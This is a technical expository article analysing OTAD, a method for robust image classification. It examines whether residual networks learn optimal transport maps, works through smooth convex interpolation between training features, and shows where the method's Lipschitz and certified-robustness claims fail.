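Training never reaches the exact minimum of the objective, so suppose a trained network comes within $\delta$ of it. Switching to the pairing within each class that has the lowest transport cost would not change the loss and could lower the objective by at most $\delta$. The network's transport cost therefore exceeds that of the best pairing by at most $\delta/\alpha$. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the excess could be as large as 10. Nobody knows $\delta$ for a real network, because finding the true minimum is intractable.

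Gai and colleagues claim an optimal map only if the problem is "well solved". Karkar and colleagues (2023) assume that every block is within a small, fixed error of the ideal velocity. Neither condition is easy to check.

The OTAD experiments raise a further question, because Gai and colleagues report a weight decay of 0.0005 for them but no value of $\alpha$. Weight decay is a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and they justify its use by the earlier finding that it plays a similar role to the transport penalty. Gai and Zhang derive the connection for blocks of the form $R(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1\,\sigma(x))$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU. Since ReLU never lengthens a vector,

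$$\|R(x)\| \;\le\; \|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F\,\|x\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\|W_1\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2\big)\|x\|,$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. Small weights therefore mean small steps. A plain layer $\sigma(Wx)$ without the residual connection behaves differently, because with zero weights it sends every input to 0, a displacement of $-x$.

The bound is loose in high dimensions. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both 0.1 times the identity in 100 dimensions, it allows a step as long as $x$ itself, while the actual step is at most a hundredth of that. Weight decay also doesn't depend on where the data lie, so it doesn't directly favour a pairing with lower transport cost. Whether it leads to an optimal map in practice is an empirical question.

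### Measurements on trained networks

Gai and Zhang measured two properties of trained networks. Their line-shape score compares the length of a point's path with the straight-line distance between its ends, after rescaling all steps to equal length. A straight path scores 1, and higher scores mean more bending. For the optimal transport score, they computed the optimal transport assignment between a network's inputs and its features, then calculated the share of inputs that the network sends to the assigned feature. A score of 1 means the network's pairing is optimal.

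A network with five fully connected blocks of width 1,000, trained on MNIST with the weight decay that OTAD later used, scored 1.12 for straightness and 0.96 for optimal transport. This is close to the behaviour OTAD needs. However, Gai and Zhang note that MNIST digits of the same class resemble one another, which makes it easier for weight decay to straighten the paths.

The results on CIFAR-10 are much less favourable. The table covers networks with ten convolutional residual blocks of constant dimension, which is the setting the theory applies to.

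| Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Line-shape score | Optimal transport score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 3.79 | 0.681 |
| 0.0005 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 3.68 | 0.753 |
| 0.001 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 3.90 | 0.826 |
| 0.005 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 2.70 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 96.6 | 88.5 | 2.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 93.7 | 88.1 | 2.28 | 0.016 |

Weight decay makes the paths straighter, but the optimal transport score collapses once the network fits its training data. The most accurate network sends only 1.2% of the points to the same feature as the optimal assignment does. The networks with high transport scores here misclassify about a third of their training images, whereas Gai and Zhang interpret their own experiments as showing that residual networks tend to approximate the geodesic.

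A low score doesn't measure how much the suboptimal pairing adds to the transport cost. If the features of each class nearly coincide, exchanging them lowers the score but hardly changes the total distance. If they collapsed completely, the assignment within a class would be arbitrary, and we would expect only one image in a class of 1,000 to match by chance. The score of 0.012 could therefore come from harmless shuffling within classes or from crossings between classes, which would be an obstacle for OTAD. Reporting the excess transport cost and the share of mismatches that cross classes would distinguish the two.

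High scores also need careful interpretation, because if every point moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, each feature stays closest to its own input and the pairing is optimal whatever the training method. Gai and Zhang also trained larger CIFAR-10 networks that reduce the dimension in four stages, and scored each stage separately. The residual networks had an average transport score of 1 without weight decay and 0.76 at a weight decay of 0.005, so weight decay didn't cause the high score. Even if the map in every stage is optimal, the whole network's map need not be, because composing two optimal maps doesn't always give an optimal map.

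The clearest difference is between residual and plain networks. In the four-stage experiments on CIFAR-10, plain networks scored at most 0.02 for optimal transport, while residual networks scored at least 0.76. For straightness, plain networks scored at least 3.4 and residual networks at most 1.9. The residual networks were also more accurate at every setting. In the constant-dimension experiments, however, a plain network with a transport score of 0.0009 reached 88.9% test accuracy, slightly higher than the best residual network, which shows that good accuracy does not require an optimal pairing.

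For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, OTAD uses vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector. Each attention or feed-forward layer adds its output to its input, so Gai and colleagues treat it as another step of the flow. The moving point is the whole sequence of patch vectors, which has 24,576 coordinates in their CIFAR-10 model. Neither they nor Gai and Zhang report a transport score for such a network. In a recent revision of their paper, Gai and Zhang cite *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2025), which found that straighter token paths are associated with better performance in open language models. However, the CIFAR-10 results show that straightness alone doesn't make a map optimal.

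### Effects on accuracy and on the detection of attacks

Better evidence links low transport cost to higher accuracy on ordinary test data. Karkar and colleagues (2020) trained nine-block residual networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from various random starting weights, and found a strong negative correlation between transport cost and test accuracy. The starting weights may have affected both quantities, so the correlation alone doesn't show that reducing transport cost improves accuracy.

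They then tested the penalty on points arranged in two concentric circles. A well-initialised network classified every test point correctly, while one whose starting weights were far too large averaged 98% accuracy. Adding the transport penalty to the second network raised its accuracy to 99.7%. On images, Karkar and colleagues (2023) found accuracy gains of 2.8 percentage points on CIFAR-100 (from 74.4% to 77.2%), 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

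The 2023 work uses transport to detect adversarial examples. For each block, the detector records the size of the step and its angle to a fixed direction, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) uses these to classify the input as clean or attacked. Half of the test inputs were attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Against AutoAttack, training the network with the transport penalty raised the detector's accuracy from 88.9% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.9% to 87.6% on CIFAR-100, but left it at about 81% on TinyImageNet.

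When the detector had trained only on single-step attacks, the penalty helped less against unfamiliar attacks and sometimes reduced the detector's accuracy. An attacker who knew which features the detector used could get 14% of the previously detected adversarial examples past it.

The theoretical case for the detector rests on the Hölder continuity on clean data described in the previous section. To extend it from the whole map to the separate blocks, let $T_t(x)$ be the position at time $t$ of a point that started at $x$. The optimal velocity is then

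$$v_t = (T-\mathrm{id})\circ T_t^{-1},$$

where $\mathrm{id}$ leaves every point in place. We trace a point back to where it started and read off its total displacement. Under the same assumptions as before, both operations are Hölder continuous on the data, so each block is too, up to the approximation error. For inputs outside the data region, Karkar and colleagues prove a weaker bound that grows with the distance from the region, under the added assumption that the velocity is smooth and Lipschitz.

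Monotonicity alone gives a stronger result in the middle of the flow. For $0 < t < 1$, the velocity is Lipschitz along the paths of the data, with a constant of at most $\max(1/t, 1/(1-t))$. This bound is 2 at the midpoint but grows to infinity as $t$ approaches 0. The map that splits a disc and moves the halves apart shows why. At the midpoint, the halves are 1 apart and their velocities differ by 2, so the slope is exactly 2. At the start, points on either side of the cut are arbitrarily close but have opposite velocities. The first blocks of the network therefore have to separate nearby inputs from different classes, and an attacker can exploit the sudden change in direction there.

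### Why the trained network remains vulnerable

Training evaluates the transport penalty only at the positions that training points pass through. Even a network that pairs those points optimally can behave badly between them. Take a single residual block with

$$R(x) = 1 - \cos(40\pi x),$$

and training points at 0 and 1, one from each class, with the threshold at 0.5. Neither training point moves, so the penalty is zero and the pairing is optimal. But an attacker who moves the first input from 0 to 0.01 moves its feature to 0.70, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

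Gai and Zhang argue that an optimal map makes a classifier robust because it keeps the paths of different points apart. If two inputs are a distance $a$ apart and their features a distance $b$ apart, monotonicity implies that their paths never come closer than

$$\frac{ab}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

at the same moment. For $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the minimum distance is 2.4. This result covers pairs of points that the optimal map transports, but a perturbed input is a new point with a path of its own. In the cosine example, the paths of the two training points stay 1 apart throughout, and this does nothing to stop the attack.

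Finlay and colleagues recognised the same limitation in neural ODEs, which replace a fixed number of blocks with a numerical solver for the flow. They point out that the kinetic penalty straightens paths only for training data, so the map may be irregular for perturbed images, and they therefore added a penalty on the squared derivatives of the velocity. On CIFAR-10, the two penalties together cut the training time of an image generator from 91.3 to 31.8 hours, with almost the same quality of fit (3.38 bits per dimension instead of 3.36, where lower is better). This confirms that the penalties simplify the flow, but only for generators, whose target is a fixed Gaussian distribution and whose loss involves no labels. The derivative penalty also applies only along the paths of training points. In the cosine example, the derivative of $R$ is zero at both training points, so this penalty would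 be zero.

Weight decay constrains the network at every input, since a block applies the same weights to all of them, but the bound it gives is too loose to certify a useful radius. Gai and colleagues acknowledge that their network can remain vulnerable to small perturbations even if it has learned the optimal pairing. For their MNIST network, they estimated a local Lipschitz constant of about 5.6 for perturbations of size 0.3. They therefore keep the pairs $(x_i, z_i)$ and the linear classifier $H$, but compute the features of new inputs by interpolation instead of with the residual network.

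## Convex interpolation of a transport map

To classify new inputs, OTAD needs a map that takes each training input $x_i$ to its feature $z_i$ and changes slowly between training inputs. An optimal transport map is the gradient of a convex potential, so Gai and colleagues look for a convex $\varphi$ with $\nabla\varphi(x_i) = z_i$ for every $i$.

They require $\varphi$ to be $L$-smooth, which makes its gradient $L$-Lipschitz, and $l$-strongly convex, which means that $\varphi(x) - \tfrac{l}{2}\|x\|^2$ is still convex. Together the two conditions give

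$$l\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|\nabla\varphi(x)-\nabla\varphi(x')\| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The constant $L$ limits how much the map can stretch distances, and $l$ limits how much it can shrink them. The main experiments start with $l = 0$, which allows the features of a class to coincide. The paper calls the task the convex integration problem.

### When a smooth convex potential exists

Nobody can search through all functions, but a finite set of inequalities settles whether a suitable one exists. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015), in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*, derived these inequalities to study how slowly optimisation algorithms can converge. Let $u_i$ be the value of the potential at $x_i$. For $0 \le l < L$, a potential with these values and gradients exists if and only if every pair $i, j$ satisfies

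$$u_i \;\ge\; u_j + \langle z_j, h\rangle + \frac{l}{2}\|h\|^2 + \frac{\|g-l\,h\|^2}{2(L-l)},$$

where $h = x_i-x_j$ is the difference between the inputs and $g = z_i-z_j$ is the difference between the features.

With $l = 0$ this becomes

$$u_i \;\ge\; u_j + \langle z_j, x_i-x_j\rangle + \frac{\|z_i-z_j\|^2}{2L}.$$

The first two terms on the right add up to the height at $x_i$ of the tangent drawn at $x_j$, and a convex function never falls below its tangents. The last term comes from smoothness. If the gradient can change only at a limited rate, a potential whose gradient differs at the two points must rise above the tangent by at least this amount.

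Take two training points on a line, $x = 0$ with feature 0 and $x = 1$ with feature 1.5. Only differences between the values matter, so set $u = 0$ at $x = 0$ and let $u$ be the value at $x = 1$. For $L = 2$ the two inequalities are

$$u \ge \frac{1.5^2}{4} = 0.5625 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \ge u - 1.5 + 0.5625,$$

so $u$ can lie anywhere between 0.5625 and 0.9375. For $L = 1$ they require $u \ge 1.125$ and $u \le 0.375$, which is impossible. The last column of the table gives the features that potentials with each $L$ can have at the midpoint, $x = 0.5$.

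| $L$ | Lowest $u$ | Highest $u$ | Possible features at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.125 | 0.375 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0 to 1.5 |

At $L = 1.5$, the slope of the straight line through the two points, there is exactly one solution. At $L = 3$, the training points barely restrict the midpoint.

Taylor and colleagues show that convexity and a Lipschitz condition on the listed features are too weak together. In the example, $u = 1.5$ meets both conditions, since neither point lies below the other's tangent and the features differ by less than $2 \times 1$. But the tangent at $x = 1$ then has slope 1.5 and passes through the point at $x = 0$. A potential with slope 0 at that point would fall below the tangent just to the right of zero, so only a potential with a kink at zero fits.

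The Lipschitz bound on the features follows from the inequalities. If we add the inequality for $(i,j)$ to the one for $(j,i)$, the values cancel and leave

$$\langle z_i-z_j,\; x_i-x_j\rangle \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L}\|z_i-z_j\|^2.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most $\|z_i-z_j\|\,\|x_i-x_j\|$. Dividing by $\|z_i-z_j\|$ gives $\|z_i-z_j\| \le L\|x_i-x_j\|$.

Checking pairs in this way is not enough to show that a potential exists, because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, the values must also cancel consistently around longer cycles of points. For instance, three inputs could lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre, with each feature obtained by rotating its input by 60 degrees around the centre. With $L = 2$, a potential fits any two of the three. But adding the three inequalities in one direction around the triangle gives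 $0 \ge 9/(2L)$, which no finite $L$ satisfies.

The triangle fails because each feature is as close to the next corner as to its own, so pairing every feature with the next corner instead gives the same total squared distance. If the network's pairing is the only one that minimises this total, every cycle has some slack and a large enough $L$ makes all the inequalities hold. If another pairing has a smaller total, no convex potential fits, even one with kinks. OTAD needs the pairing to be optimal only among the points it uses for each query.

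### The two programs for each query

For a query $x'$, OTAD uses only the $K$ nearest training inputs, usually ten. Gai and colleagues ignore distant points because transport maps may be discontinuous. They then solve two optimisation problems with MOSEK, a commercial solver.

The linear program finds values $u_i$ for the neighbours. The inputs and features are known, so the inequalities are linear in the $u_i$. Ten neighbours give 90 inequalities in ten unknowns. The method can use any feasible values, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

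A quadratically constrained program then finds the new feature $z'$ together with the potential's value $v$ at the query. For $l = 0$ it is

$$\min_{v,\,z'} \; v \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \;\ge\; u_i + \langle z_i, x'-x_i\rangle + \frac{1}{2L}\|z'-z_i\|^2 \;\text{ for every neighbour } i.$$

Every potential that fits the neighbours must satisfy these constraints at $x'$, so its value there cannot be below the minimum. A theorem in Taylor's doctoral thesis shows that some potential attains this minimum and has gradient $z'$ at $x'$.

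In the two-point example, take $L = 2$, $u = 0.75$ and the query $x' = 0.5$. The constraints become

$$v \ge \frac{z'^2}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad v \ge \frac{(z'-1.5)^2}{4}.$$

The smallest $v$ that satisfies both occurs where the two curves cross, at $z' = 0.75$ and $v \approx 0.141$. Repeating the calculation for other queries gives $z' = 0$ up to $x' = 0.125$, then $z' = 2x' - 0.25$ up to $x' = 0.875$, and $z' = 1.5$ beyond that. Between the two flat sections, the map rises at the maximum slope of 2, although a straight line with slope 1.5 would also fit.

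Other potentials fit the same values. Taylor and colleagues construct one from upper bounds on the function instead of lower bounds. At $x' = 0.25$, their potential gives a feature of 0.5, while the program above gives 0.25. Choosing the smallest $v$ is therefore a convention that affects the output.

The feature at the midpoint also depends on the choice of $u$. If the linear program returns 0.5625 instead of 0.75, the feature falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and if it returns 0.9375, the feature rises to 1.0. If the classifier's threshold is 0.75, the decision boundary between the two training points can lie anywhere from 0.375 to 0.625, depending on which feasible value the solver returns.

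#### The new feature as a weighted average

Gai and colleagues describe OTAD as a form of weighted nearest-neighbour classification. For $l = 0$ this is literally true, although they don't derive it. The largest of several numbers is also their largest possible weighted average, so we can rewrite the program as

$$\min_{z'} \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_i \lambda_i \Big( u_i + \langle z_i, x'-x_i\rangle + \frac{1}{2L}\|z'-z_i\|^2 \Big),$$

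where the weights $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum doesn't change the result, because the expression is convex in $z'$ and linear in $\lambda$. For fixed weights, the $z'$ that minimises the sum is

$$z' = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i.$$

The new feature is therefore always a weighted average of the neighbours' features. At the midpoint of the example, both weights are one half.

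The weighted form also affects how much computation each query needs. Gai and colleagues give the complexity of the quadratically constrained program as order $(K+d)^3$, where $K$ is the number of neighbours and $d$ is the dimension of the features. With ten neighbours, the cube is about 500 million for their MNIST network, which has $d = 784$. For their CIFAR-10 transformer, which has $d = 24{,}576$, it is about 15 trillion, roughly 30,000 times as much. The number of neighbours has little effect in either case because $d$ is much larger than $K$.

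For $l = 0$, however, a solver needs to find only the $K$ weights. It can compute the inner products between the neighbours once, in time proportional to $K^2 d$, and then solve a problem with ten unknowns. The cubic dependence on $d$ comes from how Gai and colleagues formulate the program, not from interpolation itself. To speed up the computation, they instead train a network to imitate the solver.

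### Neighbours that no potential fits

The linear program may have no solution, as with $L = 1$ in the example. Gai and colleagues then raise $L$, lower $l$ and try again. If $L$ would exceed a set tolerance, they look for a violated inequality and delete or replace a neighbour involved in it.

The MNIST experiments change both constants in steps of 0.2. If $L$ starts at 1, the example becomes feasible at the third step, when $L = 1.6$. But raising $L$ doesn't always help. If the inputs 0 and 1 have the features 1 and 0, the features violate monotonicity, so no convex potential fits them, however large $L$ is.

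Lowering $l$ can solve this problem, but the potential may no longer be convex, because a negative $l$ lets it curve downwards. Gai and colleagues start with $l = 0$, and their printed algorithm sets no lower limit, so the first failed attempt makes $l$ negative. After five steps $l$ reaches $-1$, and the potential $x - x^2/2$ fits the two reversed features. If all the inputs are distinct, then for any gradients prescribed at them there is a smooth function with those gradients, so enough steps will always produce a feasible problem.

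The gradient of such a function is still Lipschitz, with a constant of at most $\max(L, |l|)$, but it may no longer be an optimal transport map. Such an implementation would accept any network's features, even if the network had not learned an optimal pairing. Gai and colleagues define the problem only for strongly convex functions and don't discuss negative values of $l$.

There is another complication in the printed algorithm. It uses the relaxed constants to find the values $u_i$, but then computes the new feature with the original $L$ and $l$. Suppose $L = 1$ originally, and the linear program succeeds at 1.6 and returns $u = 0.75$. With $L = 1$, the second program gives

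$$z' = x' + 0.25$$

between the two points. The slope is 1, as intended, but the features at the training inputs are now 0.25 and 1.25 instead of 0 and 1.5. This version keeps the chosen Lipschitz constant and gives up the exact fit. Using $L = 1.6$ in both programs would do the opposite. Whenever the neighbours are infeasible at the original $L$, OTAD cannot have both the exact fit and the original constant, although its stated aim is a Lipschitz function that agrees with the network on the training set.

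Deleting a neighbour restores feasibility without changing $L$, but the result can depend on the choice of neighbour. In the example with $L = 1$, each inequality involves both points, so deleting either one removes the conflict. Deleting the point at 1 gives every query the feature 0, and deleting the point at 0 gives every query the feature 1.5.

### What the Lipschitz guarantee covers

Gai and colleagues interpolate "to guarantee the local Lipschitz property". This works if the neighbours, their values and the constants stay fixed, because the second program then describes the same $L$-smooth potential at every query, and its gradient is $L$-Lipschitz. For $l = 0$, that holds even if the potential doesn't fit the neighbours exactly.

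But each query uses its own neighbours, so the smooth potential that produces its feature may differ from another query's. An attacker compares the outputs at two queries. Gai and colleagues do not prove a bound on the difference between those outputs, and simple cases show that it can be large.

With $K = 1$, the new feature is the feature of the nearest training input. The map is constant around each training input, so its local Lipschitz constant there is zero. But in the two-point example, it jumps from 0 to 1.5 at $x' = 0.5$.

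Larger neighbour sets can also produce jumps. Suppose a third training point lies at 1.1 with feature 1.5, and let $K = 2$, $L = 2$ and $u = 0.75$. Just below $x' = 0.55$, the nearest inputs are 0 and 1, and the feature is 0.85. Just above it, the nearest inputs are 1 and 1.1, which both have feature 1.5, so the feature is 1.5. The output changes by 0.65 over an arbitrarily small distance. If the classifier's threshold is 1.0, an attacker can cross it there with an arbitrarily small perturbation. One potential with $L = 2$ fits all three training points without a jump, so the change of neighbours causes the discontinuity rather than the data.

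The values can cause jumps too. The linear program doesn't involve the query, so a deterministic solver should return the same values for the same neighbours in the same order. But the order by distance changes as the query moves, and a solver might then return different feasible values. In the two-point example, this alone could change the feature at the midpoint by up to 0.5. The potential may also change if the algorithm raises $L$ or deletes a neighbour for one query but not for a nearby one.

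A weaker bound does survive these changes. Suppose two queries are $\epsilon$ apart and have a neighbour in common at distance $D$ from the first. If both potentials fit this neighbour exactly and are $L$-smooth, each new feature differs from the neighbour's feature by at most $L$ times the distance to it. The two new features therefore differ by at most

$$L(2D+\epsilon).$$

A Lipschitz map would satisfy the bound $L\epsilon$. With $L = 2$, $D = 8$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, this bound is 1, while the bound for the interpolated map is 33. The interpolated value at each query depends on the query's training neighbours, which are usually much further away than the size of an attacker's perturbation.

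Gai and colleagues also estimated the local Lipschitz constant of OTAD on MNIST, for perturbations of size about 0.3. The estimate rose with $L - l$, so the constants affect how quickly the map changes. But an estimate from finitely many points is only a lower bound and can easily miss a jump.

#### Conditions for a certified radius

Let $D_K$ and $D_{K+1}$ be the distances from the query to its $K$-th and $(K+1)$-th nearest training inputs. By the triangle inequality, perturbing the query by $\epsilon$ changes its distance to each training input by at most $\epsilon$, so the same $K$ inputs remain nearest as long as $\epsilon < (D_{K+1}-D_K)/2$.

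Suppose also that the values and constants depend only on which neighbours OTAD uses, not on their order. The features are then $L$-Lipschitz within this distance. The linear classifier $H$ reads the features and can stretch distances by at most its spectral norm $\|H\|$, so combining the earlier margin formula with the limit on the neighbours gives

$$\text{certified radius} = \min\!\Big( \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|H\|},\; \frac{D_{K+1}-D_K}{2} \Big).$$

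Here $L$ must be the constant used in the second program. With a margin of 2, $L = 2$ and $\|H\| = 1$, the first term is 0.71. If the tenth and eleventh neighbours are at distances 8.00 and 8.02, the second term is 0.01 and determines the radius. In a large training set the gap between consecutive distances is usually small, so this certificate would rarely reach the standard budget of 36/255. Certifying a larger radius would require a bound on the jumps between neighbour sets.

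A different argument avoids the jumps when the neighbours agree. For $l = 0$ the new feature is a weighted average of the neighbours' features, so its class scores are the same weighted average of the neighbours' scores. If $H$ assigns every neighbour to the same class, that class therefore wins for the query, whatever values and weights the solver finds. Let $D_{\text{other}}$ be the distance to the nearest training input that $H$ assigns to another class. After a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, all $K$ neighbours still lie within $D_K + 2\epsilon$ of the original query. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

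$$\frac{D_{\text{other}}-D_K}{2}.$$

If the tenth neighbour is at distance 5.0 and the nearest input from another class is at 5.6, the certified radius is 0.3. This certificate requires exact averaging and a search by $\ell_2$ distance. Deleting neighbours doesn't affect it as long as at least one remains, but replacing them with more distant points could.

The constant $L$ does not appear in this certificate. An ordinary nearest-neighbour vote would have the same certified radius, so interpolation does not improve certified robustness when the neighbours agree.

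How often the neighbours agree on a class depends on the data. Gai and colleagues tested a simpler classifier that applies $H$ to the plain average of the features of the ten nearest neighbours in $\ell_2$ distance. It was correct on 95.0% of MNIST test images but only 35.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. This classifier is correct whenever all ten neighbours belong to the correct class, so these figures are upper bounds on how often that happens. Most CIFAR-10 images would therefore need a certificate that covers mixed neighbours, the case where jumps matter.

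The transformer version interpolates after converting image patches into vectors, so a certificate for changes to the pixels also requires multiplying $L$ by the Lipschitz constant of that conversion.

### One potential for all the data

The simplest way to remove the jumps is to fit a single potential and use it for every query, as Paty and colleagues do in the work on regularity described earlier. They compute the values and features at all the source points once, then solve the same quadratically constrained program as OTAD at each new point. If they impose smoothness on the whole space, every query uses the same constraints, so the resulting map is $L$-Lipschitz everywhere.

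Their problem always has a solution because they don't prescribe the features. They alternate between finding the optimal transport plan from the current features to the target points and, with that plan fixed, moving the features as close to their targets as the interpolation inequalities allow. For the two-point example with $L = 1$, the best features are 0.25 and 1.25, which the printed OTAD algorithm also produced above. In one dimension, the inequalities require only that the slope of the map between consecutive points lies between $l$ and $L$. Without the lower bound $l$, an algorithm can solve the problem exactly in time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ points.

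Paty and colleagues also allow the map to be discontinuous by dividing the space into cells, typically by clustering the source points, and requiring smoothness only within each cell. In one test, the true map cut a ball in half and moved the halves apart. The error in the estimated transport distance was large with too few cells, because the regularity constraint was too strict, and large again with too many.

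These cells stay fixed, whereas OTAD's neighbour sets follow the query. Each clustering cell consists of the points closest to one centre, so the nearest possible jump is easy to locate. For a query $x$ in the cell with centre $c$, the distance to the boundary with another centre $c'$ is

$$\frac{\|x-c'\|^2-\|x-c\|^2}{2\,\|c-c'\|}.$$

The smallest of these distances over all other centres would give a region in which the Lipschitz constant holds. Paty and colleagues do not study adversarial attacks or compute such a region, but their construction would support a certificate that does not require a bound on the jumps.

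They prove that if the true potential is $l$-strongly convex and $L$-smooth on the whole space, their estimate of the Wasserstein distance converges to the correct value as the number of samples grows. They prove no rate of convergence, and the estimate does not converge if $L$ is smaller than the true map's Lipschitz constant. The result therefore does not cover a classification map that jumps between touching classes. It also concerns an average over the data, while an attacker looks for the worst point.

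Their experiments suggest that smoothness helps a map extend to new points. In 30 dimensions, their estimate of the Wasserstein distance from 60 samples could be more accurate than the standard estimate from 1,000. They also used the method to transfer labels between collections of office photographs from different sources. Across twelve pairs of collections, average accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 70.6% for unregularised transport and 87.1% for the best competing regulariser. None of the photographs were perturbed, so this experiment did not test robustness.

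Scale is the main obstacle to using one potential in a classifier. For the office photographs, Paty and colleagues first reduced each source collection to 40 cluster centres. A single potential for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would have to satisfy about 2.5 billion inequalities, and each query would involve 50,000 constraints instead of ten. The same $L$ would also have to apply to every pair of images. A small $L$ would force the potential to bring the features of nearby images from different classes closer together, reducing the margins between them.

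## A classifier built on interpolated transport: OTAD and its variants

OTAD computes the feature of a new image by interpolating between the features a trained network produces for the training images. For photographs, Gai and colleagues use a transformer-based version called OTAD-T.

### One image through OTAD-T

Take a test photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10.

1. OTAD-T cuts the photograph into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A linear map turns the 48 numbers in each patch into 384, and a further vector encodes the patch's position. Together the patches form an embedding with 24,576 coordinates.
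2. It searches the training set for the ten images nearest to the photograph. The search can use plain $\ell_2$ distance, or the distance between features that a separate metric network computes.
3. It looks up the embeddings of these ten images and the features that the trained transformer gave them. The two programs from the previous section then compute a feature for the photograph, starting with $L = 2$ and $l = 0$.
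4. The linear classifier $H$ scores this feature, and the class with the highest score wins.

If nine of the neighbours are dogs and one is a cat, the new feature is a weighted average of nine dog features and one cat feature. The weights depend on where the photograph's embedding lies relative to the neighbours' embeddings.

The transformer's blocks produce only the training features, which OTAD-T can store in advance, and never process the test photograph. A perturbation can therefore affect the prediction either by moving the embedding, which changes the weights, or by changing which ten images the search returns. The constant $L$ limits only the effect of moving the embedding.

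### The variants and their running times

The method first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper, *ResNet-Induced Convex Integration Model*. That version had the same two steps but used only residual networks, and the paper claimed good results only for data that a residual network of constant dimension can fit well. The full paper keeps this version under the name OTAD and applies it to handwritten digits, gene activity in retina cells and the chemistry of red wine. On the retina data, which has seven cell types and 500 genes per cell, OTAD classified 86.6% of the cells correctly, and 73.9% under a BPDA attack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.

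Constant dimension is a restriction, because an MNIST digit has to remain a list of 784 numbers throughout the network. A transformer loosens this restriction by first expanding the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 24,576 coordinates and then keeping the dimension fixed. The transformers used in OTAD-T reach 90.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.2% on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

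The third variant, OTAD-T-NN, replaces the solver with another transformer. Its input has 21 tokens: the embedding of the query, the embeddings of the ten neighbours and the features of the ten neighbours. Gai and colleagues train it to minimise the squared difference between its output and the solver's, using images from the training set and leaving each image out of its own neighbour list.

This makes classification much faster. The average time per image falls from 1.96 seconds to 0.0046 on CIFAR-10, and from 11.2 seconds to 0.014 on ImageNet. Of the 11.2 seconds, the solver spends 9.5 on the quadratically constrained program, 1.6 on the linear one and 0.02 on the search for neighbours. Its time also varies widely between images, with a standard deviation of 10.8 seconds. Much of this time may be avoidable, since the second program reduces to finding ten weights when $l = 0$.

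Training the replacement also takes time, because the solver must first produce the answers that the replacement learns from. At 1.96 seconds per image, solving the problem for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one after another would take about 27 hours.

The replacement also gives up the solver's Lipschitz bound, even while the neighbours stay the same. If its output is always within $\eta$ of the solver's, two queries a distance $\epsilon$ apart can have features that differ by

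$$L\epsilon + 2\eta.$$

A small average error on the training images says little about $\eta$, because an attacker looks for inputs where the error is large.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Gai and colleagues compared interpolation with the simpler classifier from the previous section, which averages the neighbours' features. Both methods used $\ell_2$ distance to find neighbours. The figures are percentage accuracies on unperturbed images.

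| Data and method | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 15 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interpolation | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| MNIST, plain average | 96.2 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, interpolation | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10, plain average | 34.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |

Interpolation is better in every column, by about six points on average on CIFAR-10. (The CIFAR-10 comparison used $L = 12$, not the usual 2.) But 41.7% is less than half of the 90.3% the transformer achieves by itself. The problem is that interpolating between the features of a frog, a deer and a truck doesn't produce the feature of a dog, and a dog's nearest neighbours can be images like these because photographs that share a background colour can be close in $\ell_2$ distance.

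The metric network is there to find better neighbours. It maps an image $x$ to a vector $\psi(x)$, and Gai and colleagues train it with the triplet loss. In its usual form, each training step takes an image $a$, another image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of a different class, and reduces

$$\max\big(0,\; \|\psi(a)-\psi(p)\| - \|\psi(a)-\psi(n)\| + m\big).$$

The loss is zero once the image of the other class is at least $m$ further away than the image of the same class. So the metric network learns from the class labels to group images by class, which is very close to learning to classify them.

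With a small three-block residual network as the metric network, OTAD-T reaches 91.2% on CIFAR-10, nearly 50 points more than with $\ell_2$ distance and slightly more than the transformer alone. Gai and colleagues describe this as two networks cooperating, but the metric network seems to account for most of the accuracy. As explained earlier, interpolation can affect the prediction only when $H$ assigns the neighbours to different classes. Measuring the accuracy of a simple vote among the ten images that the metric network selects would be a useful control.

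#### Fewer images to choose from

An experiment on ImageNet comes closer to isolating the effect of interpolation. To save memory, Gai and colleagues searched for neighbours in random subsets of the training data, of 1 to 50 images per class. The metric network was a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with attacks at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.

| Images per class | Solver, no attack | Solver, BPDA | Trained replacement, no attack | Trained replacement, AutoAttack |
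|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.8 | 68.1 | 78.8 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 77.4 | 58.6 |
| 5 | 68.4 | 56.2 | 65.0 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 0.1 |

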